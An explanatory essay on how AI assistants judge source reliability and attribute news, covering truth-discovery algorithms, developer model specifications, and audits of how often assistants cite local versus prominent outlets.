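An assistant needs to know how reliable its sources are to judge a claim with Bayes' rule, but measuring their reliability requires knowing which of their past claims were true. Computer scientists have tried to avoid this circularity by estimating the reliability of sources and the truth of claims at the same time.

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu presented in 2007, was an early attempt to judge claims individually. It starts by giving every website the same trust score. It then scores each claim using the trust scores of the sites that make it, resets each site's trust score to the average score of its claims, and repeats. In the basic formula, a claim's score is 1 minus the product of the sites' chances of being wrong. Two sites with a trust score of 0.8 give a claim 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and five give it 0.9997.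 Because websites copy one another, Yin and colleagues damped these scores by a fixed factor, which discounts independent agreement as heavily as copied agreement.

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied the approach to billions of web pages. Their software extracted facts consisting of a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They defined a site's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives is correct. A site therefore loses nothing for covering few subjects, whereas Google's 2003 patent application had rewarded size. The basic procedure has four steps:

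1. Give every source an accuracy of 0.8.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate the probability of each competing value.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. A source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A, and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. Its report therefore multiplies the odds of its value over any one rival by nA/(1 − A). If n is 10, this ratio is 190 for a source with an accuracy of 0.95, and 10 for a source with an accuracy of 0.5. One source of the first kind therefore outweighs two of the second kind that agree with each other, whose combined ratio is 100, but not three, whose combined ratio is 1,000.

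Dong and colleagues' main improvement was to separate a website's errors from the far more common errors of the software reading it. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA and two give it as Kenya, but five extraction programs of varying quality produce 12 readings of each. The model identifies the unreliable programs and discounts their readings. Assistants need a similar safeguard, because one that misreads a page in the regional language may conclude that the station got the story wrong.

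The websites' accuracy scores had almost no relation to their PageRank. Dong and colleagues randomly sampled 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9, checked some of the facts by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but their accuracy scores were in the bottom half.

This is good evidence that links measure something other than accuracy, at least for facts like birthplaces and nationalities, but it is weaker evidence about breaking news. The algorithm assumes that each question has one true value, while a correct death toll can be out of date within hours. It also needs plenty of facts from each site. Dong and colleagues had pages from 26 million websites and could reliably extract at least five facts from only 5.6 million of them, so many small outlets would have no score.

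*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method in RA-RAG, a system that searches before it answers. RA-RAG generates a separate answer from each source's documents and discards any answer those documents don't support. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and gives the answer with the highest total. To set the weights, it first uses each source to answer a batch of test questions and scores the source by how often its answers match the weighted majority, recalculating until the scores settle.

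In one example, somebody asks when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* starts. Two sources say November 2018 and one says November 2017, so a simple majority vote gives 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third's at 0.89, and it correctly answered 2017.

Hwang and colleagues created 1,000 artificial sources and had the system consult only four for each question. When it chose the four most reliable sources, whether or not they covered the subject, it answered 69% of questions correctly. When it chose the four most reliable sources that had something relevant, it answered 77% correctly, nearly as many as when it consulted all 1,000 (78%). This result bears directly on local outlets, because the four most reliable newspapers in the world might have published nothing relevant to the village question.

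Hwang and colleagues also tested their scoring method on real sources, using Google News to check claims. It correctly classified about 94% of claims by two politicians, but only 80% of posts from an X account that covers breaking news. It estimated that account's reliability at 66%, although 74% of the posts were true. The researchers attribute this to the shortage of other sources covering recent events. A local station that is often the first or only one to report a story could be scored too low for the same reason.

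### When most sources repeat one error

All these methods use agreement between sources to decide which to trust, so they fail when most sources copy the same mistake. Suppose five outlets report the tolls of ten attacks. The agency gets six right, and two websites reprint all its figures. The station and a local newspaper work separately and get nine right each. Their mistakes are on different attacks, both of which the agency got right. If an algorithm takes the most common figure as the truth, it will choose the agency's figure for all ten attacks, including the four the agency got wrong.

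| Outlet | True accuracy | Score if every outlet has a vote | Score if the agency and its reprints share one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Two reprinting sites | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Station | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Local newspaper | 90% | 50% | 90% |

With five votes, the algorithm gives the least accurate outlets perfect scores. Repeating the calculation makes the error worse because it gives the agency and its reprints more weight. If the copies are merged into one vote, the station and the newspaper outvote the agency on the four tolls it got wrong, and every score is correct.

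RA-RAG can cope with a majority of bad sources under some conditions. In its hardest test, up to seven of the nine sources were wrong 90% of the time. Simple voting did badly once more than four sources were this unreliable, while RA-RAG still did well, presumably because the bad sources did not all give the same wrong answers. If seven sources had repeated the same false answers, those answers would have won the first round of voting, and the agreement among the seven would then have made them look reliable.

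Some outside knowledge of the truth can break the loop. When Dong and colleagues used a database of known facts to help set the starting scores, instead of giving every source 0.8, a standard measure of how well the system identified true facts rose from 0.44 to 0.69 out of 1. A court or an inquiry might eventually establish the tolls of some attacks, and even a few of these would show that the agency and its reprints had the same errors.

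Detecting copies across the whole web was still an unsolved problem when Dong and colleagues wrote. An assistant has an easier task because it reads perhaps a few dozen pages per question. It can look for identical sentences, shared misspellings and credits to a news agency. It will have more trouble detecting when reporters relied on the same unnamed official, since their stories may have no wording in common.

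Even a suspicion of copying should change the assistant's answer a lot. Suppose the local and prominent outlets both report the attack on the second village, and the assistant thinks the prominent outlet is equally likely to have done its own reporting or to automatically reprint everything the local outlet publishes. The ratio for the prominent report is then (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1), or about 1.3, and the probability of an attack is 0.72. If the assistant established that the prominent outlet had sent its own reporter, the probability would rise to 0.98.

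## The case for naming the sources and letting the reader judge

An assistant that weighs reports with Bayes' rule ends up with a probability, but the person who asked sees only the sentence it writes. If that sentence is "about 60 people probably died", the reader can't tell whether it rests on a count of bodies or on two phone calls, and has no way to notice that the assistant misjudged the station. Under the fourth proposal, the assistant would show its evidence instead. It would say who reports what, how each source could know, and where the reports conflict. For the village, it might write:

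> Reports of the death toll conflict. A radio station in the nearest town says 60 people died, but its web page doesn't give a source for the number. The government says 12 and hasn't said who counted. A wire agency reported the government's figure from the capital, about 1,000 km away, and the other sites I found with that figure reprinted the agency's story. I found no count from a hospital, an aid group or a named witness.

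This answer attributes the 12 to the government instead of the agency, and it keeps readers from counting the reprints as confirmations.

The best argument for answering this way is that some readers know things the assistant doesn't. A woman with cousins in one of the hamlets may know that soldiers never went there, and an aid worker may remember what the same ministry announced after the last attack. An assistant's mistaken verdict also reaches far more people than one newspaper reader's. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason for themselves partly because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could have an outsized effect on society.

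### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, says that ChatGPT should "fairly describe significant views", particularly those that reliable sources support, and give citations when appropriate. The passage doesn't define a reliable source. It says the model should divide its attention among views according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support", and in the village these two standards conflict. The figure of 12 is widely accepted if acceptance is measured by how many sites repeat it, but all those sites rely on one official statement.

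OpenAI also wants the model to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. For uncertain numbers, it recommends a range or words such as "about" or "or more", which suits its example of how many large animal species died out in the last ice age. A range works badly for the village, though, because "between 12 and 60" suggests that 35 is a reasonable guess, when nobody has reported a number near 35.

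Another of OpenAI's examples shows how easily an answer can hide a conflict between sources. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. After a web search, the approved answer gives 6,972,807, a figure that the statistics site Worldometer derived from United Nations data. OpenAI marks the answer 6,109,644, from Paraguay's 2022 census, as a violation because it is probably out of date. But the approved figure is 14% higher, far more than two or three years of growth could explain. The two sources almost certainly conflict, and an answer that named both would have shown the user that.

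This wording comes from the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI revised that December and again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter when someone asks why the army let 60 people die. The notes list no change to how ChatGPT should choose sources. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That would seem to rule out naming a publisher more often because OpenAI has a licence with it.

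Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be sceptical of "low-quality or unreliable websites" but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Anthropic says it might write separate guidelines on weighing search results, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude has learned a rule that would count against a small radio station.

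The rules on honesty are more useful for the village. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence even when that contradicts official bodies, so Claude need not accept the ministry's figure of 12 just because it is official. Claude should also avoid creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. "At least 12 people died" would probably break this rule if Claude had read the station's page. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", so Claude shouldn't list sources to avoid saying that one of them is wrong.

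xAI, which makes Grok, began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025. In the version from July 2025, Grok was to look for diverse sources representing all parties when analysing current events, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". It did not need to tell the user about this assumption. xAI changes these instructions often, so the wording may no longer apply. The assumption covers viewpoints, so it would affect who was to blame for the attack more than how many people died. It is also an odd fit with letting the reader judge, since a reader can't correct for a discount that the assistant keeps to itself.

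Models don't always do what these documents ask. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that, in tests, the company's models followed an early 2025 version of its rules better than its best system from the previous May did, but still had "significant room for growth".

### How often assistants name their sources

The most detailed test of naming sources is *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University. It examined how models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI handle Canadian journalism, first without web search and then with it.

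To test the models with search, the researchers took 140 articles published in February 2026, 20 from each of seven outlets. The outlets included the broadcasters CBC and Radio-Canada, the news agency Canadian Press, and two big-city papers, the *Toronto Star* and the *Montreal Gazette*. For each article, the researchers asked an ordinary question about the topic, a question that mentioned facts from the article, and a question that named the outlet or headline. They asked each question with and without the request "Please cite your sources", which produced 3,360 answers across the four models.

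When asked ordinary questions with no request for sources, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers but named a Canadian source in the text of only 28%. Gemini named one in 2% of its answers and ChatGPT in 54%. The models named the outlet that had published the article in only 1% to 16% of answers. Many links went to other sites. ChatGPT gave at least one web address in more than 90% of its answers, often for Wikipedia, Reuters, the Associated Press or an American outlet.

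| Model | Links to a Canadian news site after an ordinary question | Links to one when the question names the outlet and asks for sources | Names the outlet when the question names it and asks for sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29% | 59% | 86% |
| Claude | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Gemini | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Grok | 45% | 91% | 74% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that the models can name their sources and that companies have chosen not to make this the default. They are probably right, but the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model asked about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting" on cancelled condominiums can name the *Star* by repeating the question. ChatGPT's 54% on ordinary questions is better evidence because the model had to supply the name itself.

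A named source can also be the wrong one. In a small check of the consumer apps, Claude used facts from the *Star*'s reporting on a cancelled condominium project at a Toronto mall, but credited them to *Toronto Life*, a free publication that had covered the story second-hand. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude found the Radio-Canada article, and they found a French-language Canadian Press story only through its English version. The radio station's reporting could easily be credited to someone else too. If a newspaper in the capital repeated the station's figure in the national language, an assistant might name the newspaper and leave the reader thinking that someone 1,000 km away had counted 60 dead.

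In the part of their study without search, Bridgman and Owen asked eight models about 2,267 stories from January 2024 to February 2026, two-thirds in English and the rest in French. When a story fell within a model's training period, 74% of answers showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those answers, 92% gave no source, not even a vague reference to "Canadian media". Pressing models for names without search might make matters worse, because a language model has no reliable record of which article a fact came from, and an outlet it names from memory may be only a plausible guess.

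Some models also gave answers about events from after their training period. OpenAI's cheaper model gave a substantive answer to 72% of questions about such events, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. For example, it attributed Calgary's June 2024 water crisis to flash floods, when the cause was a broken water main. Anthropic's cheaper model gave a substantive answer to only 7% of such questions and declined the rest. Adding "according to local media" to the Calgary answer would have made it more convincing without making it more accurate.

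The 2,267 stories all came from national outlets and were the most widely covered each day. Bridgman and Owen did not test local and regional coverage, where there is less text for a model to learn from. The search results come from the companies' cheaper models in February 2026, and newer models may name sources more often. Still, models that seldom credited the *Toronto Star* probably seldom credit small-town radio stations either.

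### Whether the attributions are right

In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the others. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind.

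Broadcasters have an interest in getting credit, so they may have judged missing attributions harshly. They also know their own articles better than an outside judge would. The answers date from mid-2025, and Gemini in particular has changed a lot since then.

A wrong attribution is worse than a missing one for a reader who has to judge the sources. In a February 2025 study, the BBC found that 13% of the quotations assistants took from its articles were altered or did not appear in the article. If an assistant wrongly writes that a wire agency "confirmed" 12 deaths, a careful reader will trust the number more than a careless reader will, because the careful reader knows what such confirmation is worth.

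### What readers do with names and links

Few readers open the links, as the Reuters Institute's figure of 4% for chatbots suggested. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. At that rate, if 1,000 people read a summary about the village, perhaps ten would open any of its sources, and fewer would open the station's page, which is in a language they may not read.

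There is reason to doubt that people often take account of a source's name, though they can do so without clicking on it. A 2017 Reuters Institute study tracked British web users and then asked them where they had read particular stories. They named the right outlet 81% of the time if they had gone straight to its site, 47% if they had come from social media and 37% if they had come from a search engine. All of them had visited the outlet's own page. People who read only a chatbot's paraphrase never see that page, so they have even less to remember the outlet by.

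Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested names more directly by showing people headlines with the publisher either hidden or shown prominently. This made little difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were. One explanation is that trusted outlets mostly publish plausible headlines and distrusted ones often publish implausible headlines, so readers rarely learn anything from the name that they couldn't infer from the headline. The village is a harder case, because both tolls are plausible. A reader in London is likely to know and trust the agency but not to have heard of the station, so an answer that gave only names would push most readers toward the agency's toll of 12.

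Explaining how each source could know what it reports should help readers more than naming the source. A reader who has never heard of the station can still understand that a ministry hasn't said who did the counting. The studies above tested only names and links, so this benefit is a guess. Still, the reasoning suggests that labels on AI news, such as those proposed by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think-tank, would need to do more than list outlets.

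### When both sides get equal space

Journalists have long faced a related problem called false balance, in which a report gives two positions similar space although the evidence strongly favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles in their sample gave roughly equal attention to the views that humans contribute to warming and that it is entirely natural, long after most climate scientists had accepted a human contribution.

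Telling readers which side has more support may not undo the effect of quoting both sides. Koehler (2016) gave people the number of experts on each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side saw less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the numbers. An assistant could leave a similar impression if it writes "most evidence points to the higher toll" and then gives each side a well-written sentence.

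Suppose again that the district hospital announces that it has 40 bodies in its morgue. The government's count of 12 deaths is now wrong unless the hospital is mistaken or lying. An answer that still presented 12 and 60 as competing reports would be accurate, but it would mislead a reader who split the difference and settled on 36, which is below the hospital's count. The assistant should say that at least 40 people appear to have died, that the hospital is the source, and that the government's figure is too low. OpenAI warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, and this is close to such a case. The assistant should still include the government's figure, because it is news that a government announced 12 deaths when a hospital had 40 bodies.

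On the first morning, before the hospital reports, the assistant has less to go on, but it can still say which figure looks better. If it has found that this government announced low tolls after earlier attacks, leaving that out would withhold the most useful fact available. In the earlier calculation, that fact raised the probability of the higher toll from 67% to 80%. OpenAI tells its models not to give percentages unless asked, so ChatGPT might give both figures, so that readers can judge for themselves, and explain why the true toll is probably well above 12.

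### Choosing whom to name

Even an assistant that gives no verdict makes a judgement when it chooses which sources to name. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consults 26 pages on average and cites three, which allows 2,600 possible selections. If it cited the agency's story and two reprints, it would name its sources accurately, but the reader would have no second account to compare with the first.

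Wording also affects how readers judge the sources. "The government confirmed 12 deaths, while a local station claimed 60" contains the same two reports as "a local station reported 60 deaths, while the government admitted to 12", but few readers would get the same impression from both. The order of the sources matters too, particularly for people who read only the first sentence.

Naming every source doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an anonymous social media account says 300 people died. If the assistant has to list every figure, anyone can get a number into its answer by posting one. If it leaves that figure out, it needs a reason from one of the other three proposals: the account isn't prominent, isn't near the village, or gives no sign of how it could know.

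The last of these fits best, because the answer has to explain how each source could know anyway. Applied strictly, however, it would also exclude the station, whose page gives no basis for its figure of 60, and perhaps the government, which hasn't said who counted. The assistant can justify keeping both because the station has identifiable reporters within reach of the village, and the government has soldiers and officials who could have counted the dead, whatever it then chose to announce. The anonymous account has neither. The answer then mentions each original count once, however many sites repeat it, so the agency and its reprints take up a single sentence.

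## Do search engines and AI assistants favour prominent outlets?

An assistant can name the radio station only if a search returns the station's page. Well before chatbots could search the web, researchers were counting how often small outlets appear in search results. They argued most openly about Google News.

### The argument over Google News

Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020), in *Auditing local news presence on Google News*, collected 12.29 million results from searches for every county in the United States. Each search combined a county's name with one of 32 terms, half about local matters, such as "mayor" and "school board", and half about general ones, such as "president" and "Syria". They then classified the outlets in the results as local or national. They concluded that national outlets dominate the results unless people search for something specifically local, and that platforms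 may be diverting readers and advertising money away from local news.

Fischer and colleagues measured how unequally Google News treated outlets with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. They applied it to the number of times each outlet appeared in the results. The coefficient is the average difference in appearances between two outlets picked at random, divided by twice the average number of appearances per outlet. It is 0 if every outlet appears equally often and close to 1 if one outlet gets nearly all the appearances. They found a coefficient of 0.825.

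Magnusson (2021), an economist at Google writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Local News in Google News* that this number was badly inflated. His main objection was that Fischer and colleagues had pooled all the counties before calculating it. A Sacramento newspaper doesn't appear in searches about Boston's weather, and pooling counts its absence as inequality.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose there are 100 counties with one newspaper each, and searches in each county return that county's paper ten times and CNN ten times. The two outlets appear equally often within each county, so the coefficient there is 0. When the results are pooled, CNN has 1,000 appearances and each paper has 10, so the coefficient is 0.49.

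Magnusson calculated the coefficient separately for each county and averaged the results.

| Search terms | All counties pooled | Average of the counties |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 terms | 0.825 | 0.69 |
| 16 local terms (average) | 0.668 | 0.289 |
| 16 general terms (average) | 0.807 | 0.456 |
| "Mayor" | 0.560 | 0.109 |
| "Obituary" | 0.845 | 0.599 |

Magnusson's method is better for measuring how equally Google News treats the outlets relevant to one place. The pooled number is still useful to anyone worried about advertising money, since CNN does get half of all appearances in the made-up case. Magnusson excluded an outlet from a county's calculation if it never appeared in that county's results, so his figures can't show whether Google News ignored a local paper completely.

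Neither version shows which outlets appear most often. If a county's own paper appears 19 times and CNN once, the coefficient is 0.45, even though the local paper dominates. The share of results from local outlets is more useful, and Magnusson had the stronger case on this. He read the shares off Fischer and colleagues' published charts because their code gave him different values. For local terms, at least two-thirds of the results seemed to come from local outlets. Local outlets supplied at least half of the first five results for every local term except "weather", which fell just short.

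These shares are hard to reconcile with what the researchers told the public. In *How Google is hurting local news*, Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka (2020) wrote that Google News put far more national outlets at the top "even for local queries". Their example was a search for "early voting" a week before the 2020 presidential election. Only 20% of the first ten results came from local outlets, and the top result was national almost 74% of the time. But early voting was also a national story that week.

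National outlets led on general topics and could also lead on subjects that mattered both nationally and locally, such as "early voting". An attack or a flood that makes the national news is more like those subjects than a mainly local one such as "school board", so local outlets might do badly on the regional events that outsiders ask about.

Fischer and colleagues also found that the number of local outlets in a county was unrelated to the chance of seeing one in the results. Lelkes and colleagues add that the chance was the same in places with no local outlets. Any local outlet that appeared there must have been based elsewhere, so "local" in this audit describes a type of outlet, not its distance from the reader. A search could return many small newspapers but none from the relevant district.

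### An attack in Manchester

On 2 October 2025 a man drove a car at people outside a synagogue in Manchester, England, then attacked with a knife. Two men died. The *Manchester Evening News* had eight people at the scene and 28 working on the story. *Google appears to prioritise global newsbrands over local ones* (Tobitt, 2025) recorded what Google showed in its "Top stories" box.

| Time | Outlets in the box |
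|---|---|
| About 15 minutes after the story broke | The *Manchester Evening News* (through its Facebook page), *The Sun*, Sky News, *Daily Express*, National World |
| Mid-afternoon | BBC (twice), CNN, Al Jazeera, *Financial Times* |
| 2 pm the next day | BBC (three times), Al Jazeera, *The New York Times* |

The local paper was the first to name the suspect, but Google again linked to its Facebook page instead of its website. At least once, the paper first appeared on page eight of the ordinary results. People who already knew the paper could search for it by name, and such searches tripled. But someone in another country who had never heard of it had to rely on the ranking, as presumably would an assistant that searched for "Manchester synagogue attack".

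Google replied that it had checked and found the paper's coverage in "Top stories". The article it meant was an interview published four days after the attack. Barry Adams, a consultant who advises news publishers on search, told Tobitt that Google strongly prefers outlets with high authority when critical news breaks. He said that in practice the biggest sites tend to rank highest, despite the topic authority system, which is supposed to favour outlets that know the area. Adams doesn't work for Google, but his account fits the company's statement that it looks for the most authoritative information in a crisis.

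This is one case, and it was reported because the local paper did badly. The same paper ranked highly in September 2025, when the former boxer Ricky Hatton died. The outlets that displaced it weren't all distant, since the BBC has a large base in Salford, next to Manchester.

### Events in nine Latin American countries

Kerche and colleagues made the fullest comparison of search engines and AI models. They used GDELT, a database that sorts the world's news coverage into events, and took the most-mentioned and least-mentioned events from a month in April and May 2025. They removed events that didn't belong to the country in question, which left 1,901. They asked, for example, where exactly robbers had held up a truck on a Mexican highway. Every event needed at least five mentions in the database, so they could not have included an attack that only one radio station had reported.

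They put the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo and to four AI models with web search, making 49,207 requests in all. They imitated four types of user by changing the language and apparent location. For local users, who were in the country and searched in its language, 41.3% of the news sources that the search engines returned were domestic. The table shows how many percentage points each model's domestic share was above or below the search engines' average.

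| User | Location | Language | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Event's country | Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | United States | Local | +1.5* | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | Event's country | English | +5.9 | +1.0* | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | United States | English | +3.4 | −0.4* | −2.3 | +1.8 |

\* The difference could easily be due to chance.

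For a local user, about four in ten news sources from a search engine were domestic, compared with about three in ten from Perplexity. Results for the other users were mixed, and two of the models gave a foreigner slightly more domestic news than search engines did. The person in London asking about the village is closest to the foreigner, so the audit gives little reason to think that switching from a search engine to an assistant would reduce the share of domestic sources that person sees.

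The search engines' own 41.3% is low compared with an earlier count that Kerche and colleagues cite. On the Google News home page, 88.9% of the sources in the Brazilian edition were domestic, as were 78.3% in the Mexican edition and 63% in the Colombian. A home page shows the day's main stories to a national audience, whereas many of the audit's questions were about events of interest in other countries too.

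#### How many outlets the answers draw on

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, found significant concentration in Google's results in Brazil, Britain and the United States. Kerche and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a single page of results may look fairly varied even though the same small set of busy sites keeps appearing across searches.

To measure this, Kerche and colleagues calculated an "effective number of outlets". Suppose an assistant gives two answers, one based on outlets A and B and the other on B and C. Picking one outlet at random from each answer gives four possible pairs, and only B with B matches. The chance of a match is 1/4, and the effective number is the inverse, 4. If both answers had used A and B, two of the four pairs would match, and the effective number would be 2.

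An effective number of 100 means that the answers overlap as much as if the system had drawn evenly from 100 outlets. With only two answers, the effective number is rough, and in the first case it is higher than three, the number of outlets actually used. Kerche and colleagues averaged the chance of a match over all pairs of answers, then took the inverse of that average.

| System | Local user, events in one country | Local user, all nine countries | Foreigner, events in one country | Foreigner, all nine countries |
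|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 34 | 12 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 128 | 33 | 48 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 148 | 45 | 67 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 47 | 35 | 118 |
| Google | 24 | 77 | 80 | 124 |
| Bing | 54 | 156 | 87 | 133 |
| Yahoo | 45 | 143 | 83 | 128 |

Whether a model draws on fewer outlets than a search engine for local users depends on the model and the search engine. Claude and Grok drew on more outlets than Google but fewer than Bing. For foreigners asking about one country, every model drew on far fewer outlets than any of the search engines.

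For foreigners, GPT-4o mini's effective number of outlets was 12 for events in a single country and 14 for events in all nine, so it must have used much the same outlets whether the question was about Peru or Haiti. For local users, the number rose from 16 to 34 because the outlets changed more from one country to the next.

The models were small or are now old. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024 and Grok 3 from early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Kerche and colleagues used developer APIs, which may not behave like the consumer apps. For GPT-4o mini they could see only the sources it cited, while for the other models they counted everything retrieved. An assistant may consult many more pages than it cites, so this difference may partly explain GPT-4o mini's low numbers.

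### Which outlets assistants cite elsewhere

The other audits of AI systems mostly measured how much a few outlets dominate. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) had the advantage of using real users' questions, taken from a website where people compare two AI answers and choose the better one. Of 366,087 citations collected between March and May 2025, 9% went to news outlets.

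OpenAI's models relied heavily on wire agencies, with Reuters receiving 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. The most-cited news site for Google's models was *indiatimes.com*, so the most-cited outlets differ between companies.

Yang's Gini coefficients were 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity's is higher than Google's, even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share, because Perplexity cited 1,430 different news sites and Google only 881. Many of the extra sites appeared just once or twice, and each one raises the coefficient. An assistant that cited a small radio station once would therefore have a higher coefficient than one that never cited it.

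The site's users don't seem to have cared much which outlets an answer cited. They tended to prefer longer answers, but neither the rated quality nor the political leaning of the news sources had a significant effect on their choice. A company that added local sources might therefore see no improvement in its users' ratings.

Minici and colleagues compared three models with Google News on 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs, over a week in May 2025. They asked each system for the ten latest articles in English. Google News returned articles from about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 11 for GPT-4o mini, 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's difference from Google News might be due to chance. Any large outlet covers world topics like these, so the audit tests the variety of outlets more than access to regional reporting.

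#### Britain and Australia

In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) tested four AI tools with 100 news questions in October and November 2025. The figures below come from IPPR's *Revealed* (2026) and Tobitt's *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (2026).

| Tool | Most-cited news outlet | That outlet's share of news links | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
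| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | None |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | None |
| Google's AI summaries | BBC | 41% | 52.5% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 36% |

Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, scored these results on an index that regulators use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each outlet's percentage share. The BBC's 41% alone adds 1,681 points to the score for Google's summaries, and a total of 2,000 marks a highly concentrated market. All four tools scored higher than any way British people reached online news in 2017, including search engines, social media and going straight to a publisher's site.

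Nielsen points out that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2017 ones come mostly from tracking real people and the new ones from invented questions. IPPR calls its test a small-scale experiment. An AI model wrote the questions, which covered politics, celebrities and sport, and Google produced a summary for only 61 of them. A tool that favoured one outlet on these questions could favour a different one on a regional event such as a flood in Cumbria.

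Assistants also do not seem to favour prominent outlets consistently. ChatGPT and Gemini, two of the four tools, never cited the BBC, which IPPR describes as the country's most popular and most trusted news outlet. ChatGPT cited the *Daily Mail*, another very well-known outlet, in 0% of its answers.

Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney studied 434 news summaries that Microsoft's Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth of the responses linked to Australian media, and over half of the most-referenced websites were American (University of Sydney, *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds*, 2026). When Copilot did link to Australian outlets, they were usually big ones such as Nine and the ABC (Meade, *Australian journalism 'sidelined' in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*, 2026). Koskie noticed that Copilot often wrote just "Australia"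 where a local reader would expect a more specific place name, such as Ballarat or the Kimberley.

Koskie used seven prompts that Copilot had suggested, including one asking for the day's top global stories. A low share of Australian sources is not surprising for such a question. The results show which sources Copilot gave people who used its suggested prompts, but a question about a bushfire near Ballarat might have brought up very different ones.

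#### A contrary result

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search tools with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Concentration was slightly lower in AI search, with all six tools having lower Gini coefficients than both search engines. The difference was statistically clear for Gemini and Grok, while ChatGPT differed clearly from Google but not from Bing.

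Zhang and colleagues counted all kinds of websites, not just news sites. They built most of their queries from terms trending in the United States in July and August 2025, and the biggest categories were arts and entertainment, society, and sport. An assistant could cite many different fan sites and recipe pages while still citing the same few newspapers for news.

The tools also cited fewer web addresses, an average of 4.3 per answer compared with 10.3 for the search engines, and 82% of Grok's answers cited nothing. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is partly why Grok and Gemini differ from the search engines. Among news sites alone, they found that ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than the search engines did, which matches Yang's result.

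AI search sometimes returned less popular sites than Google did. The median site Google returned ranked 746th in the world by traffic, compared with 3,912th for Copilot and 3,805th for Gemini. ChatGPT's median site ranked 713th, slightly more popular than Google's. It would therefore be wrong to say that at least two of these tools favour famous websites, although a less popular site is not necessarily based near the event.

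### What the audits compare

These results are easy to misquote because headlines about "local news" can refer to quite different comparisons.

| Audit | What it compares | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Local with national outlets | 32 terms, in every US county |
| Kerche and colleagues | Domestic with foreign outlets | Events in nine Latin American countries |
| Koskie | Domestic with foreign outlets | Seven prompts, mostly about world news |
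| IPPR | Shares of individual news brands | 100 British news questions |
| Yang | Shares of individual news outlets | Users' own questions |
| Minici and colleagues | Number of different outlets | 24 world topics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Concentration across all websites | Trending US searches |

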